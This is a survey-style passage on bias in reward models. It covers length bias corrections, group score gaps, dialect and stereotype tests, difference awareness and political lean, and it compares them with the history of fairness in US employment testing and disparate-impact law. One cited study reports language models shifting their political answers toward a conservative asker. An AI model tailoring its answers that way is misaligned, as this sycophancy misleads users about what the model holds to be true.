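In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) correct a reward model without retraining it. They find neurons whose activity is strongly correlated with length or another surface feature, such as exclamation marks, and replace that activity with its median value. They compare this with a length penalty and with the method from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), which estimates the average score at each length and subtracts it. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for FsfairX, a reward model with a strong preference for longer answers.

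| Correction | Preferred answer longer | Preferred answer shorter | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 77.9% | 86.7% |
| Length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 89.7% |
| Post-hoc calibration | 93.5% | 86.0% | 90.1% |
| Neuron intervention | 95.3% | 78.0% | 86.8% |

As Shinoda and colleagues emphasise, their method doesn't sacrifice accuracy on one kind of pair for the other, but it changed accuracy on each by only about 0.1 points and left a gap of 17 points between them. The simpler corrections lost a little accuracy on one kind of pair and gained much more on the other.

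Post-hoc calibration can also overcorrect. RM-Bench has easy comparisons, in which the better answer also has the more elaborate style, and hard ones, in which the worse answer does. Calibration raised FsfairX's accuracy on the hard comparisons from 49.8 to 80.1 percent but lowered it on the easy ones from 88.4 to 59.6 percent. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3 percent. Calibration seems to have replaced the model's preference for elaborate answers with a preference against them.

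The neuron intervention looks better when a language model learns from the reward model's choices. Raw win rates rose by 1.5 to 2.7 points in three of four settings, with answers of about the same length, and fell by 0.6 points in the fourth. The length penalty and calibration raised length-controlled win rates in every setting, but usually lowered raw ones. In one setting, they also raised the average number of exclamation marks per answer from 0.50 to more than 0.60. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that correcting one bias can push training toward others, and penalising length may cause overconfidence.

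Cai, Zhu and colleagues, in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, teach the reward model to distinguish a request for a certain length from a general preference for length. Their extra training examples keep the answer fixed and change the prompt. Adding a word limit to the prompt should lower the answer's score if the answer breaks the limit and raise it if the answer meets the limit. Because the answer stays the same, neither its length nor its style can explain the difference in score. They report that their reward model outperforms ODIN, and that language models trained with a DPO version of the method gave better and shorter answers than those trained with the comparison methods. But when a prompt doesn't mention length, the reward model still has to learn from ordinary comparisons how long an answer should be.

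In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) set a target that doesn't depend on taste. A reward model should prefer a correct answer to a wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or wordy. This is a form of conditional parity, with correctness held fixed. For school mathematics problems, they collected wrong answers of about 184 words and correct answers of about 171 words, then had a language model expand the correct ones to about 477 words.

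An older reward model scored the wordy versions higher. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Their developers had chosen the training data to discourage a bias toward length, and apparently overcorrected.

The correction, mechanistic reward shaping, changes the network's internal state h, a list of numbers from which the model computes its score. The method subtracts the average state for concise correct answers from the average state for wordy ones and scales the result to length 1, giving a direction p. It then replaces h with h − (p · h)p, which removes the part of h that lies along p. This greatly reduced the difference in accuracy between concise and wordy answers.

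Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across five reward models fell slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. Fein and colleagues show that the loss is statistically smaller than 5 points, but 5 points is a generous limit, since only about that much separates the five best models on the benchmark's leaderboard. Best-of-n sampling gives more direct evidence. When the reward models chose among 64 answers to new mathematics problems, the average correlation between score and length within a prompt fell in magnitude from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of correct choices rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. The gain is small, but a judge's preference for long or short answers can't explain it, because each answer is either right or wrong.

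## Score differences between groups of people

A mathematics answer is either right or wrong, so researchers can compare short and long answers of equal quality. It is harder to hold quality fixed when comparing groups of people, and the strength of the evidence depends largely on whether the researchers did so.

### Eight academic fields

The usual test for bias replaces a word such as "he" with "she" in a prompt and checks whether the output changes. Song and colleagues object that people rarely mention their own gender or occupation in a prompt, and that different groups often ask about different things. They therefore gave each group its own prompts and compared the average rewards.

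The dataset had 2,000 papers from each of eight fields, including physics, economics and quantitative biology. All of them came from arXiv, a website where researchers post their papers. Each prompt gave a paper's title and asked for an abstract, and the answer was the real abstract. Eight reward models scored all 16,000 abstracts.

In all eight reward models, average scores differed between fields by much more than chance could explain. At least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields differed significantly in each model. Song and colleagues conclude that all eight models are unfair.

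With this many abstracts, even small gaps between fields are statistically significant. The pairwise test can detect a gap of about a tenth of the standard deviation of scores within a field. The published test statistics imply that field accounts for 3 to 18 percent of the variation in scores, depending on the model, and the rest is variation between abstracts in the same field.

By the paper's definition, even a large gap would be unfair only if the abstracts were equally good. Song and colleagues assume they are because experts wrote them, but experts in different fields write different kinds of abstract. If mathematicians tend to state a theorem in two sentences while biologists summarise their methods and results, a reader may reasonably find the biologists' abstracts more helpful. Alternatively, the reward models may overrate length. The gap may also be an accidental result of training,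 since every abstract answers a different prompt. Nobody rated the abstracts, so we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

Song and colleagues treat fields as social groups because occupation is a demographic attribute. Economists would have a complaint if chatbots answered economics questions badly, but a low average score on economics prompts doesn't show that they do. A constant shift in scores cancels when a developer compares answers to the same prompt. A more relevant test would be whether a reward model picks the better of two economics answers as reliably as it picks the better of two physics answers. The benchmark can't measure this because it has only one answer per prompt.

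Song and colleagues compare reward models by dividing each model's largest gap between two fields by its average score. The zero point of a reward scale is arbitrary, so this ratio is arbitrary too. If two fields average 1 and 3, the gap is 100 percent of the mean. Adding 10 to every score changes that to 17 percent, and subtracting 3 changes it to −200 percent. The last column of the table, calculated from the published test statistics, depends on neither the zero point nor the units.

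| Reward model | Rank on RewardBench | Largest gap divided by mean score | Share of variation between fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1 | 12% | 16% |
| ArmoRM | 2 | 10% | 3% |
| GRM | 8 | 82% | 6% |
| FsfairX | 12 | −112% | 9% |
| Eurus | 16 | 40% | 6% |
| Tulu 2.5 | 19 | 263% | 14% |
| RM-Mistral | 22 | 111% | 11% |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT | 23 | 87% | 18% |

Song and colleagues conclude that better reward models are fairer, because the two highest-ranked models have the smallest gaps relative to their means. However, when the differences are measured as a share of variation, Nemotron's are the second largest of the eight models. Higher-ranked models do tend to have smaller shares among the other seven, but seven models are weak evidence. Even if the pattern holds, a smaller share is fairer only if the differences are bias.

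The reward models also tend to score the same fields highest. Nemotron's field averages correlate at 0.82 to 0.99 with those of five other models. Song and colleagues suspect a systemic bias from similar training data, but the averages would also correlate if the models measured quality accurately. Nemotron's correlations with the remaining two models are −0.26 and −0.74, so the field averages of at least some models must reflect something other than quality.

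Reward models can also agree because they started from the same language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten reward models to score single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Llama gave higher scores to words about achievement and ability than models built on Gemma did, and lower scores to words about love and friendship. The difference appeared even when the preference data and training method were identical.

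### The same text in two dialects

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) come much closer to holding quality fixed. They compare African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak, with what they call White Mainstream English.

The study started with 1,843 RewardBench prompts, excluding programming questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. A set of rules then translated every prompt and answer into African American Language (AAL). Ten rules change the grammar, for example by turning "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" into "What my partner iPhone PIN?", and ten more change spelling to reflect pronunciation. AAL speakers had checked the rules in earlier projects.

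All 17 reward models picked the preferred answer less often in AAL. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, or about 74 extra mistakes in 1,843 pairs, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. On the iPhone question, one model correctly favoured refusing to reveal the PIN in the mainstream version but favoured revealing it in the AAL version.

This is better evidence of bias than the gaps between academic fields. The translation changes the dialect but is meant to keep the meaning, so the better answer should still be better. Accuracy also doesn't depend on prompt levels. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn less reliably what makes a good answer to an AAL speaker, which would harm those speakers. FARO's limit on accuracy differences between groups targets this kind of gap.

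The main weakness is the translation. In the earlier check of the spelling rules, raters gave the translations 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. Some of the drop may therefore come from unnatural text rather than from AAL. Testing a version with the same number of misspellings, but none from any dialect, would help separate the two effects.

Evidence on whether reward models give lower scores to AAL itself is more mixed. On the translated answers, all 17 models scored mainstream English higher. On 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored AAL higher and two showed no clear difference. Most of those texts were social media posts, and the models scored them without a prompt, so neither set of results is conclusive.

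Mire and colleagues also kept an AAL prompt fixed and changed only the dialect of the answer. Every reward model scored the mainstream answer higher, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. The researchers see this as steering users away from their own dialect. But they cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Higher scores for mainstream answers could therefore partly match what users want, whereas no user benefits when a reward model scores the worse of two answers higher.

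### Benchmark rank and stereotypes

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* uses StereoSet to test whether better reward models are generally fairer. If they were, a developer could choose one with a high benchmark score. Each short context in StereoSet has one stereotypical continuation, one that contradicts the stereotype and one that is irrelevant.

Skywork-8B, a highly ranked reward model, gave the higher score to the continuation that contradicted the stereotype in 49 percent of 2,123 pairs. The total was close to an even split because opposite tendencies in different categories nearly cancelled out. The figure was 36 percent for gender and 42 percent for profession, but 57 percent for race and 60 percent for religion.

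Across 24 models, those with higher RewardBench scores avoided racial and religious stereotypes more often, with rank correlations of 0.56 and 0.52, respectively. For gender, the correlation was −0.37, which could be due to chance. The results for race and religion came mostly from differences between families of base models, and within a family, a higher benchmark score wasn't associated with less stereotyping.

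Two tests of the same bias can also give different results. ArmoRM, which had the smallest differences between academic fields, was close to neutral between sentences about someone's occupation that differed only in their pronoun. But on StereoSet, it scored the gender stereotype higher in about two thirds of pairs.

A reward model can also avoid stereotypes but favour irrelevant text. InternLM2-7B avoided stereotypes more than the other four models that the paper examines closely, but it preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant stereotypical one in 56 percent of pairs, compared with 5 to 13 percent for the other four. When the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation, InternLM2-7B's figure fell to 13 percent, so the wording of the test explains much of the result. Even so, a developer who measured only stereotype avoidance could end up with a reward model that favours irrelevant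 answers.

### Where groups should get different answers

Swapping one group for another is a fair test only if the group shouldn't affect the answer. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, point out that the group sometimes should affect it, as with the American military draft, which applies to men but not to women. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks and found that 32 reward a model for treating all groups alike.

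They built eight benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In half the questions the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. Four benchmarks concern facts about religion, employment, American law and asylum. One legal question asks which item a shop that bans headwear could refuse to let a job applicant wear, with a baseball cap, a hijab and neither as the options. The correct answer is the cap, because the law requires employers to accommodate religious practice. The other four depend on values, with questions such as whether there should be more effort to recruit Black Americans into a given occupation.

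Suppose a model picks the right group in A of the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and wrongly picks a group in W of the 1,000 that don't. The two measures are then

difference awareness = A / 1,000, and contextual awareness = A / (A + W).

A model that never distinguishes between groups has a difference awareness of 0. A model that always picks a group, and picks the correct group whenever there is one, scores 1 on difference awareness but 0.5 on the second measure.

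Wang and colleagues tested ten language models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness benchmarks but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias usually made difference awareness worse. For example, some models correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but answered that neither sex was after being told to avoid bias.

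These were chatbots rather than reward models, but the same problem can arise with rewards. A reward model should score the statement that the American draft applies to men higher than the same statement about women. A penalty for any score difference between groups would push the two scores together, even though only the first statement is true. The benchmarks based on values are less clear-cut, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. On those, a score gap will look like bias to someone who opposes affirmative action and like signal to someone who supports it.

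Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, decide whether a question called for a distinction before answering it. On the four benchmarks based on values, this produced higher difference awareness than any of four other prompting methods in 28 of 40 model-benchmark combinations. A higher score on that measure alone could also come from drawing distinctions more often on all questions. The prompt's wording can affect the score too. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports that one Qwen3 model's difference awareness on the legal questions ranged from 0.44 to 0.55 across 22 versions of the prompt.

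A developer can limit parity to cases where the group is irrelevant. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference affects what a correct answer requires. They found that ordinary reinforcement learning improved answers overall but widened the differences in quality between groups. Their method trains a language model to answer both prompts in a pair equally well, but only when the group doesn't matter.

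Demir and colleagues take the answer written for a man, reword it to refer to a woman, and score it under the woman's prompt. This avoids comparing raw rewards across the two prompts, whose levels may differ. Suppose the reward model adds 0.5 to every answer when the prompt mentions a man. If the language model gives a man and a woman the same advice, the raw rewards might be 3.0 and 2.5, and training would correct for a gap that doesn't exist in the answers. When both answers are scored under the woman's prompt, they each get 2.5, so there is no gap to correct. Demir and colleagues report that the method reduced differences between groups without lowering overall quality, and that the trained models still adapted their answers where race or gender was relevant.

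### Truthfulness and political lean

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, found a score gap that is harder to classify. They used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of political statements, each pairing a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. Three public reward models all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

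Fulay and colleagues then trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four datasets, covering science questions, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and simple facts written by AI. They trained models of three sizes on each dataset, and the models favoured left-leaning statements in 11 of the 12 combinations. Larger models usually leaned further left.

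Unlike the dialect pairs, which kept the meaning fixed, the opposing political statements share only a topic, so the gap could be signal if left-leaning statements were more often true. Hagendorff (2025) argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that a left lean follows from training models to be honest and harmless, and that calling it a bias is a mistake. An honest model has to accept the evidence on climate change and vaccines, which people on the far right reject more often. Hagendorff also argues that avoiding harm and discrimination is closer to left-wing than to right-wing values.

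The results by topic don't fit the argument from honesty very well. The table gives the average score of right-leaning statements minus that of left-leaning ones, calculated from the regression that Fulay and colleagues published. The two columns are on different scales.

| Topic | Trained on true and false statements | Public reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Labor unions | −0.23 | −0.67 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 | −0.86 |
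| Climate change | −0.07 | −1.37 |
| Taxation | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 | −0.48 |

The models trained on true statements lean left more than three times as strongly on labor unions, where much of the disagreement is about values, as on climate change, where scientists largely agree. If truth explained the lean, it should be stronger on climate change. Hagendorff's argument from harmlessness doesn't apply to these models, because they were trained to reward only truth. It may apply to the public reward models, but there the lean would come from the developers' choice of values. Hagendorff accepts that developers' guidelines leave out values such as loyalty and respect for authority, which matter more to conservatives.

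Fulay and colleagues tested two other explanations. They removed political content, which made up about 2 percent of one dataset and less than 1 percent of the others, and the lean remained. They also trained a simple model that uses only short sequences of words, to check whether true statements and left-leaning statements share a style. Its scores showed a similar lean on the AI-written facts but no clear relationship on the other three datasets.

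The lean may instead come from the language models the reward models were built on, as the differences between Llama and Gemma models did. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that models' political positions correlate highly with those in their training data. Training the same reward models with the true and false labels swapped would help test this. The lean should reverse if it came from learning to prefer truth and remain if it came from the original language model. The statements could also cause the lean, since GPT-3.5 may have written more persuasively for one side.

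Later studies only partly confirm these findings. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, compared language models with German parties and also found that larger models leaned further left. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found a left lean in all six models tested, but their answers moved to the right when the person asking was a conservative Republican. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared how seven reward models scored answers to survey questions with how Americans answered them. The scores best matched the opinions of people from the South with less formal education, which isn't what one would expect if the models simply leaned left.

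According to *The Neutral Mask* (2026), the political lean found in earlier studies may be an artifact of tests that force a model to choose between fixed answers. But in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 people rated open-ended responses to political questions, and every model except Grok received higher average approval from liberals than from conservatives.

Approval from people on both sides is a more sensible target for political answers than equal scores for opposing statements. A reward model could give a high score to an answer that explains both positions on the death penalty without having to give the two positions equal scores. On a factual question, though, one side may reject a true answer, so a developer still has to check the facts before treating unequal approval as bias.

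## How educational and employment testing separated bias from real differences

Test makers had to interpret score gaps between groups long before anyone trained a reward model. In the United States, black candidates averaged lower scores than white candidates on many standardised tests, and a licence, a job or a college place could depend on the result. The gap might come from a faulty test or from a real difference in candidates' opportunities to learn. Test makers, courts and Congress responded in several ways, some of which closely resemble the proposals for equalising rewards.

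### Choosing questions with small gaps

In 1976, the Golden Rule Insurance Company and several black candidates sued over the Illinois examination for insurance agents. They argued that it had little to do with the job and unfairly excluded black people. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), the country's largest test maker, wrote the examination and settled the case in November 1984.

According to Toch's *Test Organization, Insurance Firm Settle Bias Suit* (1984), a question met the settlement's standard if at least 40 percent of black candidates and at least 40 percent of white candidates answered it correctly, and the two groups' rates differed by less than 15 percentage points. For seven years, ETS had to build new versions of the examination from such questions as long as it had enough of them. It also had to publish the results by race. ETS paid no damages and admitted no fault, and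 it estimated that most existing questions already met the standard.

Martin Shapiro, a psychologist who advised Golden Rule, defended the rule by arguing that if two questions cover the same content and are equally difficult, there is no good reason to use the one with the larger racial gap. In *Minimizing Unnecessary Racial Differences in Occupational Testing* (1989), Shapiro and Golden Rule's lawyers, Slutsky and Watt, add that the profession's own methods had failed to reduce racial differences, and that the settlement was a practical substitute.

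ETS's general counsel replied that inferring bias from a difference in performance was an "unwarranted inferential leap". In *Implications of the Golden Rule Settlement for Test Construction* (1987), Robert Linn and Fritz Drasgow tried the procedure on SAT questions. They found that it didn't detect biased questions and might make tests less reliable and less valid.

An invented example shows why. Suppose 70 percent of one group and 50 percent of another have learned the material. A sharp question is one that 95 percent of those who have learned the material answer correctly, compared with only 15 percent of those who haven't. A blunt question is one that 70 percent of those who have learned the material answer correctly, compared with 50 percent of those who haven't.

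| | Group 1 correct | Group 2 correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp question | 71% | 55% | 16 points |
| Blunt question | 64% | 60% | 4 points |

If the groups are equally large, the questions are about equally difficult, with 63 and 62 percent correct overall. Neither is biased, but the settlement would favour the one that measures knowledge less well. Shapiro therefore overlooks that a question with a larger gap may measure knowledge better, which is a good reason to use it.

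Supporters hoped to extend the rule to other tests. The settlement also prompted the founding of FairTest, a group that campaigns for changes to testing. FairTest's *Ten Years of Progress Toward Assessment Reform* (1995) maintains that the new method made the examination fairer without making it easier. In 1987, ETS's president, Gregory Anrig, publicly called the settlement a mistake.

A developer could make the same mistake with rewards by choosing the grading criteria whose scores differ least between coding and poetry. They might drop "does the answer do what the user asked?" and keep "is the spelling correct?", because nearly every answer in both categories is spelled correctly. The gap would shrink, but the reward model would become worse at recognising good answers.

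### Percentiles within racial groups

The General Aptitude Test Battery was a set of tests that state employment offices used when referring job-seekers to employers. In 1981, the US Employment Service gave these offices a new way to convert raw scores into percentiles. The new method compared black applicants only with other black applicants, Hispanic applicants only with other Hispanic applicants, and everyone else only with one another. The same share of each group therefore scored above any given percentile, which amounts to full demographic parity.

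A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed the practice in 1989. It found statistical grounds for continuing to adjust minority scores so that qualified black and Hispanic applicants were as likely to be referred as qualified white applicants, according to the Portland Observer's *Racially Based Score Adjustments Deemed Justified for Widely Used Employment Test* (1989). The committee reasoned that the test predicted job performance only modestly and that its errors fell more heavily on minority workers.

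This can happen even when the test underestimates nobody. In the earlier pool, scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 in group A and −1 in group B, and the top half of the pool is selected. Suppose these scores are test results that have a correlation of 0.3 with job performance, and that a given score predicts the same performance in both groups. Average performance in B is then only 0.3 standard deviations lower than in A. A good worker here means one who would perform above A's average.

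| Selection by | Good workers in A selected | Good workers in B selected | Mean performance of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 78% | 42% | 0.12 |
| Percentile within group | 60% | 62% | 0.09 |

With raw scores, a good worker in A is almost twice as likely to be hired as a good worker in B. The conversion nearly equalises their chances and lowers the performance of those hired by 0.03 standard deviations. The loss is small because the test predicts performance only weakly.

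Opponents compared applicants with the same raw score. In the example, a score of −0.5 is at the 31st percentile in A and the 69th in B, although applicants with that score have the same predicted performance in both groups. A weak test also rejects many good workers in A, who get no adjustment. The conflict was again between equalized odds and calibration, because the committee wanted equally good workers to have equal chances and its opponents wanted equal scores to count equally.

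Opponents also complained about secrecy. Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991) describes an applicant named Holman, who took the test in Virginia in 1989. Applicants received a handout falsely stating that their percentiles compared them with everyone in the country who had taken the test. The committee itself had recommended reporting a second score, calculated without regard to group, that estimated each applicant's chance of above-average performance.

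Congress ended the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, with almost no opposition. The Act forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

Converting rewards to percentiles within each task category is the same operation. The committee's main argument doesn't carry over, because fairness doesn't require a good poem to have the same chance of selection as a good program. But the size of the loss in quality matters to developers too. When the scores in this pool measured quality perfectly, equalising them lowered the quality of the selected responses by 0.10, about three times the loss in the employment example. If a reward model is only a weak guide to quality, a developer can get a variety of tasks in the training data with little loss in quality.

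### Comparing people of equal ability

Psychometricians, who study the measurement of abilities, look for biased questions by comparing people from different groups who have the same ability and checking whether one group still does worse on a particular question. Such a difference is called differential item functioning. The method is a form of conditional parity, with ability held fixed.

Because nobody can observe ability directly, test makers usually match people by their total score on the test. For each total score k, let aₖ and bₖ be the numbers of people in group 1 who got the question right and wrong, let cₖ and dₖ be the same numbers for group 2, and let nₖ be the sum of all four. The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio is

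α = Σₖ (aₖdₖ / nₖ) / Σₖ (bₖcₖ / nₖ).

Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published their common odds ratio in 1959 for medical research, and Paul Holland and Dorothy Thayer of ETS adapted it to test questions in the 1980s. A value of 1 means that, on average, matched members of the two groups have the same odds of answering a question correctly. A value of 2 means that the odds are twice as high in group 1.

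Suppose 200 people from each group answer the sharp question. For simplicity, everyone who has learned the material has a high total score and everyone else has a low one.

| Total score | Group 1 right | Group 1 wrong | Group 2 right | Group 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 133 | 7 | 95 | 5 |
| Low | 9 | 51 | 15 | 85 |
| All | 142 | 58 | 110 | 90 |

The raw gap is 16 points, but it disappears after matching because 95 percent of high scorers and 15 percent of low scorers answer correctly in both groups. The odds ratio is (2.77 + 4.78) / (2.77 + 4.78) = 1. The whole gap comes from the larger number of high scorers in group 1.

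Now suppose someone rewrites the blunt question around the word "regatta", which people in group 2 hear less often. The new wording lowers their chance of a right answer by 10 points, however much they know about insurance.

| Total score | Group 1 right | Group 1 wrong | Group 2 right | Group 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 98 | 42 | 60 | 40 |
| Low | 30 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| All | 128 | 72 | 100 | 100 |

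The raw gap is now 14 points, and a gap of 10 points remains at each total score. The odds ratio is (16.33 + 11.25) / (10.5 + 7.5) = 1.53. A test maker following the Golden Rule settlement would still choose this question over the sharp one, because its raw gap is below 15 points.

An odds ratio far from 1 doesn't prove that a question is unfair. If the unfamiliar word were "deductible" instead of "regatta", the question would test something an insurance agent has to know. Someone therefore has to read each flagged question and decide whether its extra difficulty comes from something the test should measure.

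### When the matching score is biased too

The method works only if the total score measures ability fairly. Suppose the wording of a 100-question test lowers the score of everyone in group 2 by 10 points, with the effect spread evenly across the questions. People in group 2 who would otherwise get 70 questions right get 60. The method matches them with people in group 1 who also got 60 right, and the two sets of people do equally well on each question. The odds ratio is 1 for every question, so the test looks free of bias.

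The results can mislead in another way if only half the questions are faulty. Suppose the faulty questions lower group 2's percentage of correct answers on them by 20 points. Someone in group 2 who would get 70 percent right on a fair test then gets 70 percent of the sound questions and 50 percent of the faulty ones, for a total of 60 percent. People in group 1 with the same total get 60 percent of both kinds right, so they do better on the faulty questions but worse on the sound ones. The sound questions therefore seem biased against group 1, and the scores alone can't be used to tell which half is faulty.

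Detecting a bias that affects the whole test requires a measure from outside the test. For a job test, the obvious choice is job performance. A test has predictive bias if it systematically underestimates or overestimates one group's performance. Shapiro and colleagues illustrate this with two groups that do the job equally well on average, although one scores lower on the test. A single prediction line for both groups then underestimates the job performance of the lower-scoring group.

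Employers have trouble checking a hiring test for bias because they can measure performance only for the people they hired, most of whom did well on the test. Supervisors' ratings of that performance are partly subjective, so they may be biased too.

Developers can use the same approach with rewards. Suppose a reward model adds up separate scores for correctness, clarity and tone. A developer could match programs and poems by total score and look for a component on which the two still differ. If the model under-scores poems on every component, though, that comparison won't show it, and the developer needs an outside measure such as a human rating. An employer can't observe how rejected applicants would have done the job, but a developer can have human raters grade a random sample of the answers that the filter rejected.

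### A gap as the start of an inquiry

Under American employment law, employers may have to justify a requirement that excludes one group disproportionately. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job. The Supreme Court held that they were unlawful even without proof that the company meant to discriminate. Congress wrote this rule, called disparate-impact liability, into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991.

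A disparate-impact case now has up to three steps, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The challenger must first show that a particular practice causes a gap between groups. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the challenger can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice that produces a smaller gap.

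In their Uniform Guidelines of 1978, federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for identifying adverse impact. A group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four fifths of the rate for the group selected most often. If an employer hires 50 percent of one group and 35 percent of another, the ratio is 0.7, so the employer may have to justify the practice. Hertweck and colleagues describe the rule as demographic parity with some leeway. They cite a finding by Manish Raghavan and colleagues that companies selling hiring algorithms treat it as a hard limit.

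The ratio is a crude measure. An employer that hires 5 percent of one group and 3 percent of another fails, although the rates differ by only 2 points. An employer that hires 90 percent of one group and 75 percent of another passes, although it rejects the second group at two and a half times the rate of the first.

An accurate filter can also fail the rule. In the earlier pool, 60 percent of the mathematics answers and 30 percent of the poems were good, so a perfect filter has a ratio of 0.5. By analogy with the law, the developer would have to explain the gap, and could do so by showing that the filter keeps only good answers.

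### The dispute over the guidelines in 2026

The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded on June 9, 2026 that the guidelines are unconstitutional. It argued mainly that liability for gaps pushes employers to make decisions by race. For example, the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, threw out promotion exam results because white firefighters had done better, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that this was unlawful discrimination. Under the opinion, a gap would count only as possible evidence of intentional discrimination, and aptitude tests and similar requirements would count as job-related unless they were irrational or arbitrary.

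Former leaders of the enforcement agencies disagree. In a reply summarised by the law firm Husch Blackwell, they argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on intentional discrimination and on disparate impact as compatible. They also object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined.

Zheliabovskii (2026) points out in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that the opinion doesn't change the statute or bind the courts, and that private plaintiffs can still sue. The guidelines are less secure. The federal personnel office, OPM, has already removed references to them from its hiring regulations. According to the National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the statute, planned to rescind its own interpretation of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January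 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. There was no sign of a final rule by early December.

Without the guidelines, employers would still face claims under the statute. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) adds that some American states are introducing their own rules for AI hiring tools, including requirements to test them for bias.

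The New Haven case is a useful warning for designers of reward model benchmarks. If a benchmark lowers a model's grade for any gap between categories, the easiest way to improve the grade is to center the scores, whether or not the gap is real. A benchmark modelled on the three legal steps would avoid this by letting developers keep a gap if they show that equal scores indicate equal quality in each category.

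The third step would be to check whether another reward model selects equally good answers with a smaller gap between task categories. That comparison has to use the quality of the answers each model selects from the whole pool, because accuracy on pairs of answers to the same prompt doesn't depend on how high a model scores each category overall.

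## Tests for a score gap and what they cannot show

A developer who has to justify a score gap can work through a fixed order of questions, beginning with those that cost nothing to answer:

1. Does the intended use of the scores depend on the gap?
2. Could the training data have determined it?
3. Do independent ratings show a gap of the same size?
4. Does it survive when someone changes the suspected attribute and keeps the content?
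5. Which other variables is it legitimate to hold fixed?
6. What happens to true quality once a language model has trained on the scores?

Suppose a reward model gives coding answers an average of 2.0 and medical answers an average of 0.5, a gap of 1.5 points.

### Use and training data

If the developer wants the scores for best-of-n sampling or GRPO, the gap cancels and needs no further investigation. Here, however, the developer wants to keep the top 20 percent of a pool with equal numbers of coding and medical answers. If scores in each category are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the filter keeps 37 percent of the coding answers and 3 percent of the medical ones.

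The reward model learned only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Those comparisons can't determine the score gap, but the gap may still carry some signal, as score levels did in the Poolwise tests. If the model had learned from ratings of single answers, the developer would want to know who graded the medical answers and how strictly.

### Ratings from outside the reward model

The developer draws 200 answers at random from each category and has one panel of doctors and programmers grade them from 0 to 4 by a shared standard. Reward points and rating points are different units, so the developer checks how they relate within a category. Suppose answers that score 1 point higher get ratings 0.4 points higher on average. A score gap of 1.5 then predicts a rating gap of 0.6, but the panel finds only 0.4. Two thirds of the score gap therefore reflects a real difference in quality,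 and at equal scores, medical answers are 0.2 rating points better. Adding 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 to each medical score would correct for this, and the filter would then keep 33 percent of the coding answers and 7 percent of the medical ones.

The estimate is rough. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 within each category, the 95 percent interval for the rating gap runs from 0.2 to 0.6, so the right correction could be from 0 to 1 point. With 800 answers per category, the range for the correction narrows to 0.25 to 0.75 points. The panel may also be stricter about medicine, which the developer can check by planting similarly serious errors in answers from both categories.

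### Rewriting a text twice

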